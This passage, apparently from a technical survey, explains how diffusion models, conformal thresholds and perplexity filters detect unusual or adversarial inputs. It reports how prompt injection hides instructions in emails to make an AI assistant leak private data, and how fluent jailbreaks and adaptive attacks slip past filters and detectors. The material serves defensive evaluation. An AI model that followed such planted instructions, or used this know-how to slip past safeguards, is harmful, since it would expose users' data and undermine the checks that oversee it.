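The denoiser also reveals how many dimensions the manifold has near an input. If y moves a small step along the manifold, its projection moves by the same amount. If y moves perpendicular to the manifold, its projection stays where it is. The Jacobian of f, which is the matrix of its rates of change, therefore has d eigenvalues close to 1 and D − d close to 0. Its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is about d. Writing J for the Jacobian of the gradient ∇ ln p_σ, Tweedie's formula gives

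d ≈ D + σ² tr J.

Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, study a version that adds the squared length of the gradient to the trace:

d ≈ D + σ² (tr J + ‖∇ ln p_σ‖²).

They prove that for points on a smooth manifold, the error of this formula is at most proportional to σ². On the unit circle, which has dimension 1, the formula gives 1.003 when σ is 0.1 and 1.09 when σ is 0.5. At a distance r from a flat manifold, the extra term adds r²/σ², so a large value can mean either that the manifold has many dimensions or that the point is far from it.

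A smaller σ makes the formula more accurate but harder to estimate from data. Seo and colleagues show that with n examples, the best possible squared error is on the order of 1/(nσ^d) in the worst case. The product nσ^d reflects how many examples lie within about σ of the input. This product is only about 0.05 for 50,000 examples with d = 20 and σ = 0.5, on a manifold of size about 1. The theory therefore gives little assurance that the estimate will be accurate for photographs, although a detector that only needs to rank inputs by dimension can tolerate large errors.

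Computing the trace exactly is slow because J has D rows and columns. A faster method draws a random vector v whose entries are 1 or −1 and computes v · Jv, which equals the trace on average. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) introduced FLIPD, an estimator that needs only one such trace estimate per input.

### When unfamiliar images are easy to reconstruct

At noise level σ, the network trains on inputs about σ√D away from clean images, so a clean image is unlike anything in its training. Most detectors therefore add noise to the input x before denoising it. The usual reconstruction score is the average of ‖x − f(x + σz)‖² over random noise z. On a flat manifold, the denoiser removes the perpendicular part of the noise but keeps the part in the d tangent directions, each of which adds σ² on average. The score is then

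dist(x, M)² + dσ².

Unlike the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, this score increases with the local dimension even if the model is perfect. With σ = 0.1, a photograph on a 20-dimensional part of the manifold scores 20 × 0.1² = 0.20. An unfamiliar image at distance 0.3 from an 8-dimensional part scores 0.3² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.17, so it looks more normal than the photograph.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive a general formula for this effect. It compares the best denoiser for normal images with the best denoiser for the unfamiliar ones:

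average error on unfamiliar images − average error on normal images = (U − N) + m.

N is the error of the normal-image denoiser on normal images, and U is the error of the other denoiser on unfamiliar images. The last term, m, is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar images. This term is never negative, but U − N can be negative enough to outweigh it if the unfamiliar images are simple.

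Javid and colleagues estimated these terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using SVHN's images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The house numbers were so much easier to denoise that m offset only 18% to 51% of their advantage. On average, the models therefore reconstructed house numbers better than the kind of photographs they had trained on.

Reconstruction can also fail when the dimensions are equal. Javid and colleagues analyse a case where normal data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. In the simplest version, normal inputs are −1 and 1, and the unfamiliar input is 0. The best denoiser is f(y) = tanh(y/σ²). The table gives the average squared reconstruction error and the average variance of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one.

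| Noise level σ | Error, normal | Error, unfamiliar | Variance, normal | Variance, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.01 | 0.77 | under 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With little noise, the denoiser can recover a normal input, so the unfamiliar input stands out. With a lot of noise, it always returns a value close to 0, which matches the unfamiliar input best. The variance ranks the inputs correctly at both noise levels, but the difference is small when σ = 2.

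Reconstruction error therefore measures distance only when the noise is small compared with the gaps and bends in the manifold, and when the local dimension is similar for the inputs being compared.

### Four recent detectors

SCOPED, EigenScore, GEPC and DUO all use a diffusion model without retraining it, but they take different measurements from it.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, divide the squared length of the gradient by −tr J. For an input at distance r from a flat manifold, this ratio is

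r² / [(D − d)σ²].

Noise of size σ moves an image about σ√(D − d) off the manifold, so the ratio is close to 1 for a normal image with that much noise. In practice, its usual value differs between models and data sets. SCOPED therefore learns the distribution of ratios for normal images and flags any improbable ratio, whether high or low. It does this at two noise levels, which takes two runs of the network and two Jacobian-vector products, each requiring about as much compute as another run.

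*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the clean images that could have produced a noisy input are spread. Multiplying the Jacobian of f by σ² gives the covariance matrix of these images, and *EigenScore* adds up its largest eigenvalues, usually three, at several noise levels. At the centre of the unit circle, where the denoiser changes nothing, the possible clean inputs cover the whole circle and both eigenvalues are 0.5. On the circle itself, the larger eigenvalue is only about 0.01 when σ is 0.1.

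A denoiser built for normal images doesn't always have a larger average error on unfamiliar images than on normal ones, as the SVHN results of Javid and colleagues show. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that it does, but their proof shows only that it does worse on unfamiliar images than a denoiser built for those images would. This doesn't imply that its error is larger on unfamiliar images than on normal ones.

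*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the gradient is consistent with the symmetries of the data. It flips, rotates or slightly shifts a noisy image, computes the gradient, transforms the gradient back, and compares it with the gradient for the untransformed image. The comparison covers every pixel, so it also gives a map of where the image looks unusual. On radar images of the sea, these maps highlighted ships and their wakes.

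If the data were perfectly symmetric and the model were perfect, the two gradients would agree for every input, on or off the manifold. GEPC therefore relies on errors the network makes far from its training data. Rouzoumka and colleagues give a lower bound meant to show that the score grows with distance from the manifold. The bound is useful only if the gradient changes faster than their smoothness assumption allows.

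DUO combines the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the activations in one layer respond, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix. Javid and colleagues choose the layer that best separates normal images from rotated or upside-down copies. They weight the two measurements using normal images only.

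### Near and far comparisons

Javid and colleagues compared all four detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, using each data set in turn as the normal one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a near pair because both contain small photographs of everyday things and differ only in their classes. The other ten combinations are far pairs. The table also includes DDPM-OOD, an older detector based on reconstruction. Times are for one image on an A100 graphics processor.

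| Detector | Network runs | Seconds | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | Average of far pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.873 |
| SCOPED | 2, plus 2 Jacobian products | not measured | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.807 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.840 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.923 |

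Only EigenScore and DUO did much better than chance on the near pair, and both did far better when CIFAR-10 was the normal data than when CIFAR-100 was. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a model trained on it has probably learned most of what it needs to denoise CIFAR-10. DUO was about as accurate as EigenScore on the near pair and more than 30 times faster.

Averaging over the far pairs hides some failures. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and faces as the unfamiliar data, DUO had an AUROC of only 0.544 and EigenScore 0.427, while SCOPED reached 0.821.

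DDPM-OOD did better on the far pairs than SCOPED, EigenScore or GEPC, and its AUROC for detecting SVHN after training on CIFAR-10 was 0.944. This result is compatible with the finding that models reconstruct house numbers especially well, because that finding concerns squared pixel differences, whereas DDPM-OOD, as Kamkari and colleagues point out, compares images using features from another trained network.

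SCOPED and GEPC did better in their own papers, which used one model trained on CelebA for every pair. Over nine pairs, SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.892 and GEPC 0.908, but with CIFAR-10 as normal and the similar CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, they scored only 0.477 and 0.554. In both papers, MSMA, an older detector that uses the length of the gradient at several noise levels, had a higher average of 0.928. When Barkley and colleagues picked the best single noise level for each pair, SCOPED's score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose to 0.768, but a builder can't make this choice without examples of the unfamiliar data.

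Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.869 for EigenScore, but got 0.834 with a fixed set of noise levels. Most of the difference came from detecting faces with a model trained on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.448. Javid and colleagues got an average of 0.838 in their tests.

All of these tests use images from other data sets, so they don't show how well the detectors would catch small crafted attacks.

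### A test on medical images

Hospitals have many images of healthy patients but few of rare diseases, so a detector that needs only normal examples is useful. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested such a detector on six image collections, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The detector follows an image through five steps of increasing noise, measures the gradient and how quickly it changes, and compares these measurements with those for normal images.

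The unfamiliar images in the near tests showed diseases or classes left out of the normal data, while those in the far tests came from the other collections. The table gives the average AUROC. The pretrained version used one model for all the colour collections and another for all the greyscale ones.

| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with a diffusion model | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Five-step detector, retrained for each collection | 0.778 | 0.983 |
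| Five-step detector, pretrained | 0.833 | 0.937 |

The five-step detector took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for reconstruction. Its performance varied widely between collections. The pretrained version had a near AUROC of 0.921 on one collection of tissue images but only 0.646 on another, where an earlier method reached 0.834.

Detection performance depended strongly on the training data. In the near test on blood cells, a model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs had an AUROC of 0.597. Training on blood cells raised it to 0.886, and training on a larger collection of tissue images gave 0.896. Training on all the colour medical collections combined gave only 0.775, so more varied training data can make a detector worse.

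### Purifying an input with a diffusion model

Instead of flagging a suspicious image, a system can use a diffusion model to purify it:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Remove the noise with the model, in one step or many.
3. Classify the result.

If denoising acts as projection onto the manifold, it removes the perpendicular parts of both the attack and the added noise but leaves the attack's tangent part.

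The main choice is how much noise to add. Real images have some natural variation even perpendicular to the manifold, and a denoiser at a low noise level preserves it. Beyler and Bach's formula for Gaussian data shows the consequence. If normal images vary with standard deviation a in some direction, the best denoiser multiplies a departure in that direction by

a² / (a² + σ²).

Suppose a is 2/255 in the direction of the attack, where only camera noise varies, 20/255 in a direction that changes fine detail, and 500/255 in one that changes the broad layout. The last value can exceed 1 because the direction combines changes to many pixels.

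| Added noise σ | Attack left | Fine detail left | Broad layout left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 80% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 6% | 86% | 100% |
| 40/255 | 0.2% | 20% | 99% |
| 500/255 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 50% |

Too little noise leaves most of the attack intact, while too much erases the image's fine detail and eventually its subject. A model that removes the noise in many steps invents new detail to replace what was lost, and this detail can change the label even when it looks natural.

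Removing all the noise in one step works best when the data have few dimensions. Beyler and Bach prove that for data on a flat, low-dimensional space, a full denoising step returns every output to that space. For a Gaussian that fills the whole input space, a full step also shrinks the natural variation, so at low noise it leaves the overall distribution about as far from the original as no denoising would. Removing half as much noise works much better in that case.

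These percentages apply to an attack that doesn't account for the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can concentrate on the directions in which normal images vary most, because changes in those directions survive purification.

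## Setting the threshold and measuring errors on ordinary anomalies

A builder can set a detector's threshold using normal data alone, and can limit the false-positive rate without knowing anything about the unwanted inputs.

### Calibrating on held-out data

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Before fitting anything, set aside n normal inputs.
2. Fit the manifold to the remaining data, then score the held-out inputs.
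3. Choose a target false-positive rate α. Multiply it by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th largest held-out score as the threshold.
4. Flag any new input that scores above the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out scores and a 1% target, the threshold is the 10th largest score, because 1,001 × 0.01 = 10.01, which rounds down to 10.

Suppose a new normal input comes from the same source as the held-out ones. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the probability of a false flag is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This is the conformal guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state it using a p-value,

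p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

and flag x if p(x) ≤ α. The guarantee holds for any score, however complicated the model behind it. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds that the false-positive rate is also at least k/(n + 1), so the threshold is hardly stricter than it needs to be.

The guarantee depends on future normal inputs resembling the held-out ones. If all the held-out street scenes date from summer, it doesn't cover snowy ones. It also doesn't ensure that the detector catches many unwanted inputs. Random scores would satisfy it and catch 1% of them.

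The 1% is also an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. The builder has only one set, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for every future input. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result showing that the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With a 1% target, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% is about 22% with 100 held-out inputs, 7% with 1,000 and 3% with 1,600. A higher threshold reduces this risk. With 1,000 held-out scores, setting it at the 995th smallest gives a 93% chance that the true rate is at most 1%.

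### Why the fitting data give the wrong threshold

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the training examples' scores are too low to use for setting the threshold. For example, if a detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest stored example, every stored example scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbour. A threshold set on these scores would also be zero, and the detector would flag nearly every new input.

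Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found that a Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class flagged 77% of held-out normal CIFAR-10 images, although its threshold was meant to flag 5%. This happened because the threshold was set on the data used to fit the detector. The detector also appeared to resist an attack that defeated other detectors, but only because it flagged almost everything. When the threshold was set on held-out data, the false-positive rate fell to about 5% and the apparent resistance disappeared.

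Unwanted inputs in the held-out data usually cause the opposite error. If five of the 1,000 held-out inputs are unwanted and have the five highest scores, the 10th largest score is only the fifth largest among normal inputs. The detector then flags about 0.5% of normal inputs and misses some anomalies that a lower threshold would catch. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments, but warns that false positives can increase if the unwanted inputs score lower than normal ones.

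### When one threshold doesn't suit every class

An overall false-positive rate of 1% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 95% of photographs come from a camera with noise of 2/255 per number, and 5% from one with noise of 2.4/255. With a perfect fit, 32 by 32 colour photographs from the two cameras lie about 0.43 and 0.52 from the manifold, and individual photographs differ from these values by at most about 0.02. The highest-scoring 1% all come from the noisier camera, so the detector flags 20% of that camera's photographs and none of the other's.

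The same threshold is too loose for the quieter camera. A change of length 0.25 perpendicular to both the manifold and the noise moves one of its photographs to a distance of about 0.50 from the manifold. That is far above the camera's normal range but still below the threshold.

Differences in dimension can have the same effect. For example, a diffusion model's reconstruction error rises with the local dimension even for normal images, so a single threshold flags the more varied classes more often.

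The builder can set a separate threshold for each class. The true class of a new input is unknown, so the builder should group the held-out inputs by the label the classifier gives them. For a 1% target, each group needs at least 99 inputs, because with fewer, k is zero and the detector can't flag anything. At 1,000 held-out inputs per class, 100 classes require 100,000 inputs.

### When unwanted inputs are rare

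Suppose a system receives one million inputs, of which 100 are unwanted, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False flags: 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000

Only about one in 527 flagged inputs is unwanted, so a person who reviews them all may stop looking carefully.

If the detector still caught the same 95 unwanted inputs, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095% for half its flags to be correct. The conformal procedure needs at least about 10,500 held-out inputs to set a threshold that strict, and with only that many, the threshold would depend on a single extreme score. With n held-out inputs and a target rate of α, the relative uncertainty in the false-positive rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so reducing it to 10% would take about a million held-out inputs.

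AUROC can hide this problem because it weights all false-positive rates equally, including ones no operator would accept. In an invented example, detector A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal inputs and one for unwanted inputs. Detector B scores half the unwanted inputs above every normal input but can't distinguish the other half from normal inputs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
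|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 95% | 52.5% |
| True-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | 33% | 50% |

If the operator can review only about 100 false flags per million inputs, detector B is better, despite its much lower AUROC.

A buyer should ask for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, the expected number of false flags per day, and the share of flags that would be correct given how rare the unwanted inputs are. The buyer should also ask how many normal inputs the test included, because finding no false flags among 1,000 normal inputs is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of 0.3%.

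If inputs arrive in batches, the detector can control the share of its flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts a batch's m p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false flags. It flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, on average, this keeps the share of false flags at or below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out set. With q = 10%, flagging 100 inputs out of a million requires their p-values to be at most 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 held-out inputs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper limits on the share of false flags that apply to all thresholds at once, so an operator can compare several thresholds before choosing one.

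### Whether detectors answer the right question

A well-calibrated threshold doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors built on classifiers have this problem. These detectors are meant to identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data, but some instead measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

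For the first kind, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, and the two had almost the same features. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. No other distance on those features could do much better, because the features lacked the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

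Even when the features contain the information needed to detect an anomaly, a detector may not use the right ones. Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the components that worked best for new classes made the detector worse at recognizing textures and photographs of plants and animals as anomalies. A builder can't choose components this way without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

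For the second kind, they looked at ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. A classifier's predictions for these photographs are often uncertain, although the photographs are part of its normal data. Uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also gave confident predictions for pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and the scores detected these pictures no better than chance.

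Distance from a manifold also doesn't reliably indicate classification errors. A photograph of a cat in thick fog may lie far from the manifold, so the detector flags it even if the classifier labels it correctly. A sharp photograph of a truck may lie on the manifold, so it passes even if the classifier calls it a car. If the detector flags 1% of normal inputs, regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly, it catches only about 1% of the classifier's errors on those inputs.

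Li and colleagues extend their objection to density models, because you can't tell how probable an input is under another source from how probable it is under normal data. In their example, normal inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs come from a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect density model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, does better, with an AUROC of 0.92, because it flags only large numbers.

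Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled score is a likelihood ratio: an input's density under a model of unfamiliar data divided by its density under a model of normal data. In the example, this ratio increases steadily with the number, so it also gives 0.92. But it requires a model of the unfamiliar data, which most builders lack.

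A better reply for manifold detectors is that an operator may not need to know an input's source. A classifier's test accuracy is evidence about inputs that resemble the test data. If an input lies far from all of that data, the operator has little reason to rely on the measured accuracy, whatever the input's source and even if the classifier happens to label it correctly. Distance is a reasonable measure for this narrower purpose, and the conformal threshold limits how often the detector flags normal inputs.

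This reply doesn't help a detector whose features can't distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on more varied data did better. But even with one of the largest networks, a linear classifier trained on examples of both normal and unfamiliar features had an AUROC below 0.95.

### Choosing the test anomalies

Test anomalies fall into a few broad kinds. Far anomalies, such as house numbers shown to a detector trained on photographs of animals, differ from the normal data in almost every respect. New classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog, can be much closer to the normal data. Corrupted inputs are normal inputs with added blur, noise or fog, and their correct labels stay the same.

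Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, note that earlier researchers concentrated on detecting new classes, while more recent researchers have argued for detecting the classifier's failures, including those on inputs whose labels haven't changed. These two aims can require opposite results, and a third aim, detecting any change in the data, can conflict with both. If a classifier handles a foggy photograph correctly, detectors of failures and of new classes should let it pass, but a detector of any change should flag it.

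Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or evaluated on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images included new classes from the ImageNet-OOD collection, textures, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. For three of the networks, the table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images caught by each of two scores at a false-positive rate of 5%. One score uses the classifier's highest class probability and the other uses its largest raw output. Low values of either score count as unusual.

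| Network and score | New classes | Textures | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, probability | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| ResNet-18, raw output | 15 | 43 | 27 |
| ResNet-50, probability | 23 | 34 | 30 |
| ResNet-50, raw output | 20 | 46 | 30 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, probability | 30 | 45 | 37 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, raw output | 29 | 53 | 38 |

On textures, the raw output of a ResNet-50 detects nearly half of the anomalies, more than the probability does. On new classes, the raw output detects only a fifth, and the probability does slightly better. Testing only on textures would therefore give a misleading picture of both the detection rate and which score to use. Diffusion detectors show a similar gap between far and near anomalies.

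The paper measures errors by "FPR@95", the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal ones. The probability score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across all networks and image sets.

Anomalies used to tune a detector shouldn't also be used to test it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice. A test using only bottles and cans would have made the method look reliable.

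A builder can easily obtain near anomalies by leaving out one normal class at a time, refitting the detector, and testing it on the missing class. Corrupted inputs are also easy to make. For these, the builder should record whether the classifier still gives the right label, since a flag is useful mainly when the label is wrong.

### Perplexity filters for text

For text prompts, the nearest counterpart to a distance threshold is a perplexity filter. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is

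exp(−average of ln(probability) over the tokens).

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Strictly speaking, perplexity is a density score rather than a distance. The filter flags a prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold.

The filter targets attacks that search for a string of tokens that makes a model misbehave, since these strings often look like gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) set the threshold using harmless emails, then tested the filter on emails with hidden instructions meant to make an AI assistant reveal private data. Against one attack that produces gibberish, the filter caught 75% of the emails aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false positives, and 68% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro with a false-positive rate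 of 1%. When the attack was built on another model and then used against Pro, the filter caught 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.56%, or about 5,600 false flags per million harmless emails. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

Readable attacks are much harder to catch. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of 13 safeguards for language models, set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the safeguards on one set of harmless prompts, but let through 95.8% of attacks on average. It stopped 38% of prompts from GCG, a gibberish attack, and none from the other eight attacks.

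Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily help. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) found that a filter for an image generator, with a threshold of 400, flagged safe prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), genuine financial texts averaged a perplexity of 20.1, while texts planted by an attacker averaged 11.4. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore remove genuine documents first, and a threshold set on another kind of text could fail badly on financial texts.

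Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts, many of them in languages other than English. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B, partly because they had chosen harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.88. It tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and adds up the excess over its typical uncertainty on the system's fixed instructions. A single surprising word has little effect, but a long uncertain passage pushes the total over the threshold.

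### When normal data change

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when normal inputs stop resembling the held-out ones, and even a small change can greatly increase false positives. Suppose a detector with a perfect fit has a 1% false-positive rate on 32 by 32 colour photographs with noise of 2/255 per colour value. The photographs' average distance from the manifold is 0.435, and the threshold is about 0.448. If the sensor ages and the noise rises by 5%, to 2.1/255, the average distance becomes 0.456 and the detector flags more than 90% of normal photographs. Real scores usually vary more than this, so the false-positive rate rises less sharply.

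An operator can watch for drift that raises the scores by tracking the share of inputs the detector flags. This share also rises when more unwanted inputs arrive, so a person needs to examine a sample of the flagged inputs to learn the cause. Drift that lowers the scores is harder to notice. If a better camera lowers all the scores, false flags become rarer, but the old threshold lets more unwanted inputs through. Tracking the typical score as well as the share of flagged inputs reveals drift in both directions.

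A formal test for drift has to account for the p-values all being computed from the same held-out set. Fisher's method combines the p-values of many inputs by adding up −2 ln p, then checks whether the total is too large for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are not independent. If a large batch contains three times as many inputs as the held-out set, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time. They also derived a correction and pointed to conformal tests designed for data that arrive in a stream.

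If normal scores have shifted but unwanted inputs still score higher, the builder only needs to set a new threshold from recent held-out data. If the normal data now include something the manifold doesn't cover, such as a new product or camera angle, the builder should refit the manifold. The classifier may need retraining too. Li and colleagues point out that for mild changes, such as images from another hospital, it is often better for a classifier to keep working on the images than for a detector to reject them.

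Someone should check recent inputs before the builder uses them to reset the threshold or refit the manifold. Otherwise, unwanted inputs among them can raise the threshold or become part of the fitted manifold. Refitting also changes the scores, so the builder must then set a new threshold with recent normal inputs that were not used in the new fit.

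## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Testing on a fixed set of attacks measures how often the detector catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker searches for a harmful input that the detector will accept. Such inputs often exist because any useful threshold has to allow for ordinary variation in normal inputs.

### The room inside the threshold

A detector with threshold t accepts every input within t of its fitted manifold. For 32 by 32 colour images on a 20-dimensional manifold, 3,072 − 20 = 3,052 independent directions lead away from the manifold at each point. The attacker can move an input in any combination of these directions, as long as it stays within t of the manifold.

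Even a detector with a perfect fit needs a distance threshold of about 0.448 to accept 99% of photographs with camera noise of 2/255. The unrestricted attacks of Shamir and colleagues changed a CIFAR-10 classifier's label by altering images by an average distance of 0.30. Moving that far from the manifold in any of the 3,052 directions away from it stays within the threshold, although a photograph's own noise already takes it part of the way there.

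The conformal guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who knows the detector, because it covers only normal inputs drawn at random. A high detection rate on pre-made attacks is also weak evidence that the detector will stop such an attacker, who needs only one harmful input that it accepts. A detector that catches 99% of the pre-made attacks still accepts the other 1%.

### The re-evaluations of 2017 and 2018

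In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who devised the CW attack, re-tested ten published detectors and found that all ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. The ten included the kernel density and uncertainty measures of Feinman and colleagues. The uncertainty measure held up best because it forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input. Some detectors that had worked on handwritten digits did much worse on CIFAR-10 photographs.

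Later that year, Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet's random choice of autoencoder by training their own autoencoders. Attacks built against these also fooled the defender's autoencoders almost every time, and required only slightly larger changes to the inputs.

Defense-GAN did somewhat better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%. They also found adversarial examples on the generator's own surface, where projection can't correct them. Most of the defences they studied had stopped standard attacks by making gradients hard to compute, without making the classifier more robust.

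### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr proved a general result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). He considers a system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

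1. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2, which gives x′.
2. The new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x is in this range and the system accepts x.
3. The accepted input is within ε/2 of x′, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, so the accepted input is within ε of x.
4. The system gives only the correct label to inputs that it accepts within ε of x. The new classifier returns that label, so the attack fails.

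Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 1. The system accepts inputs within 0.1 of either point, gives them that point's label, and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 0.8, because a cat moved by up to 0.8 never reaches the region labelled "dog", which starts at 0.9. If an attacker moves the cat to 0.4, the new classifier searches from 0 to 0.8. It finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 0.1, so it labels the input "cat".

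The new classifier works like a purifier, since it moves an input to a nearby accepted one before labelling it. But it may be far too slow to run. If each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can change by up to four of its 256 levels in either direction, the search covers up to 9^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out robust detectors. It shows that, with unlimited computing time, building a robust detector at ε takes at least as much information about the data as building a robust classifier at ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a robust detector at ε, though possibly a very slow one. A fast robust detector could still exist for a task where every robust classifier is slow.

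The result also doesn't cover OOD inputs from another source, or systems that rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. Such a system may accept harmful inputs within ε that the attacker can't find, but the new classifier's search could find one and return the wrong label.

### Using the reduction to judge a claim

Suppose a paper tests a detector on CIFAR-10 against attacks that may change each colour value by up to 16/255. It reports that the detector misses 5% of attacks and flags 5% of normal images, and that the classifier mislabels another 5% of normal images. Even if these failures all fall on different images, the system is robust for 85% of images. By Tramèr's argument, a classifier exists that is at least 85% accurate against changes of up to 8/255.

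This figure is higher than the best classifiers have reached. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) compare several classifiers that had adversarial training, and the best was 72% accurate against changes of 8/255. The detector paper's result would therefore imply an advance of 13 percentage points in robust classification, which probably went unnoticed. That is possible, but a weak attack is the more likely explanation. Tramèr made the same kind of comparison for more than a dozen published detectors, and for most of them the reported results implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art.

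### A feature-space detector that fell to zero

In July 2026, Borji tested Mahalanobis detectors against an attack that makes a large, visible change to an image but keeps the classifier's original, correct label. Most attacks instead make a small change that alters the label. The harm is that the classifier remains confident about an image that people can no longer recognise. In a pilot study, five people correctly labelled 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 9% of images with changes of length about 12. The classifier labelled all of them correctly.

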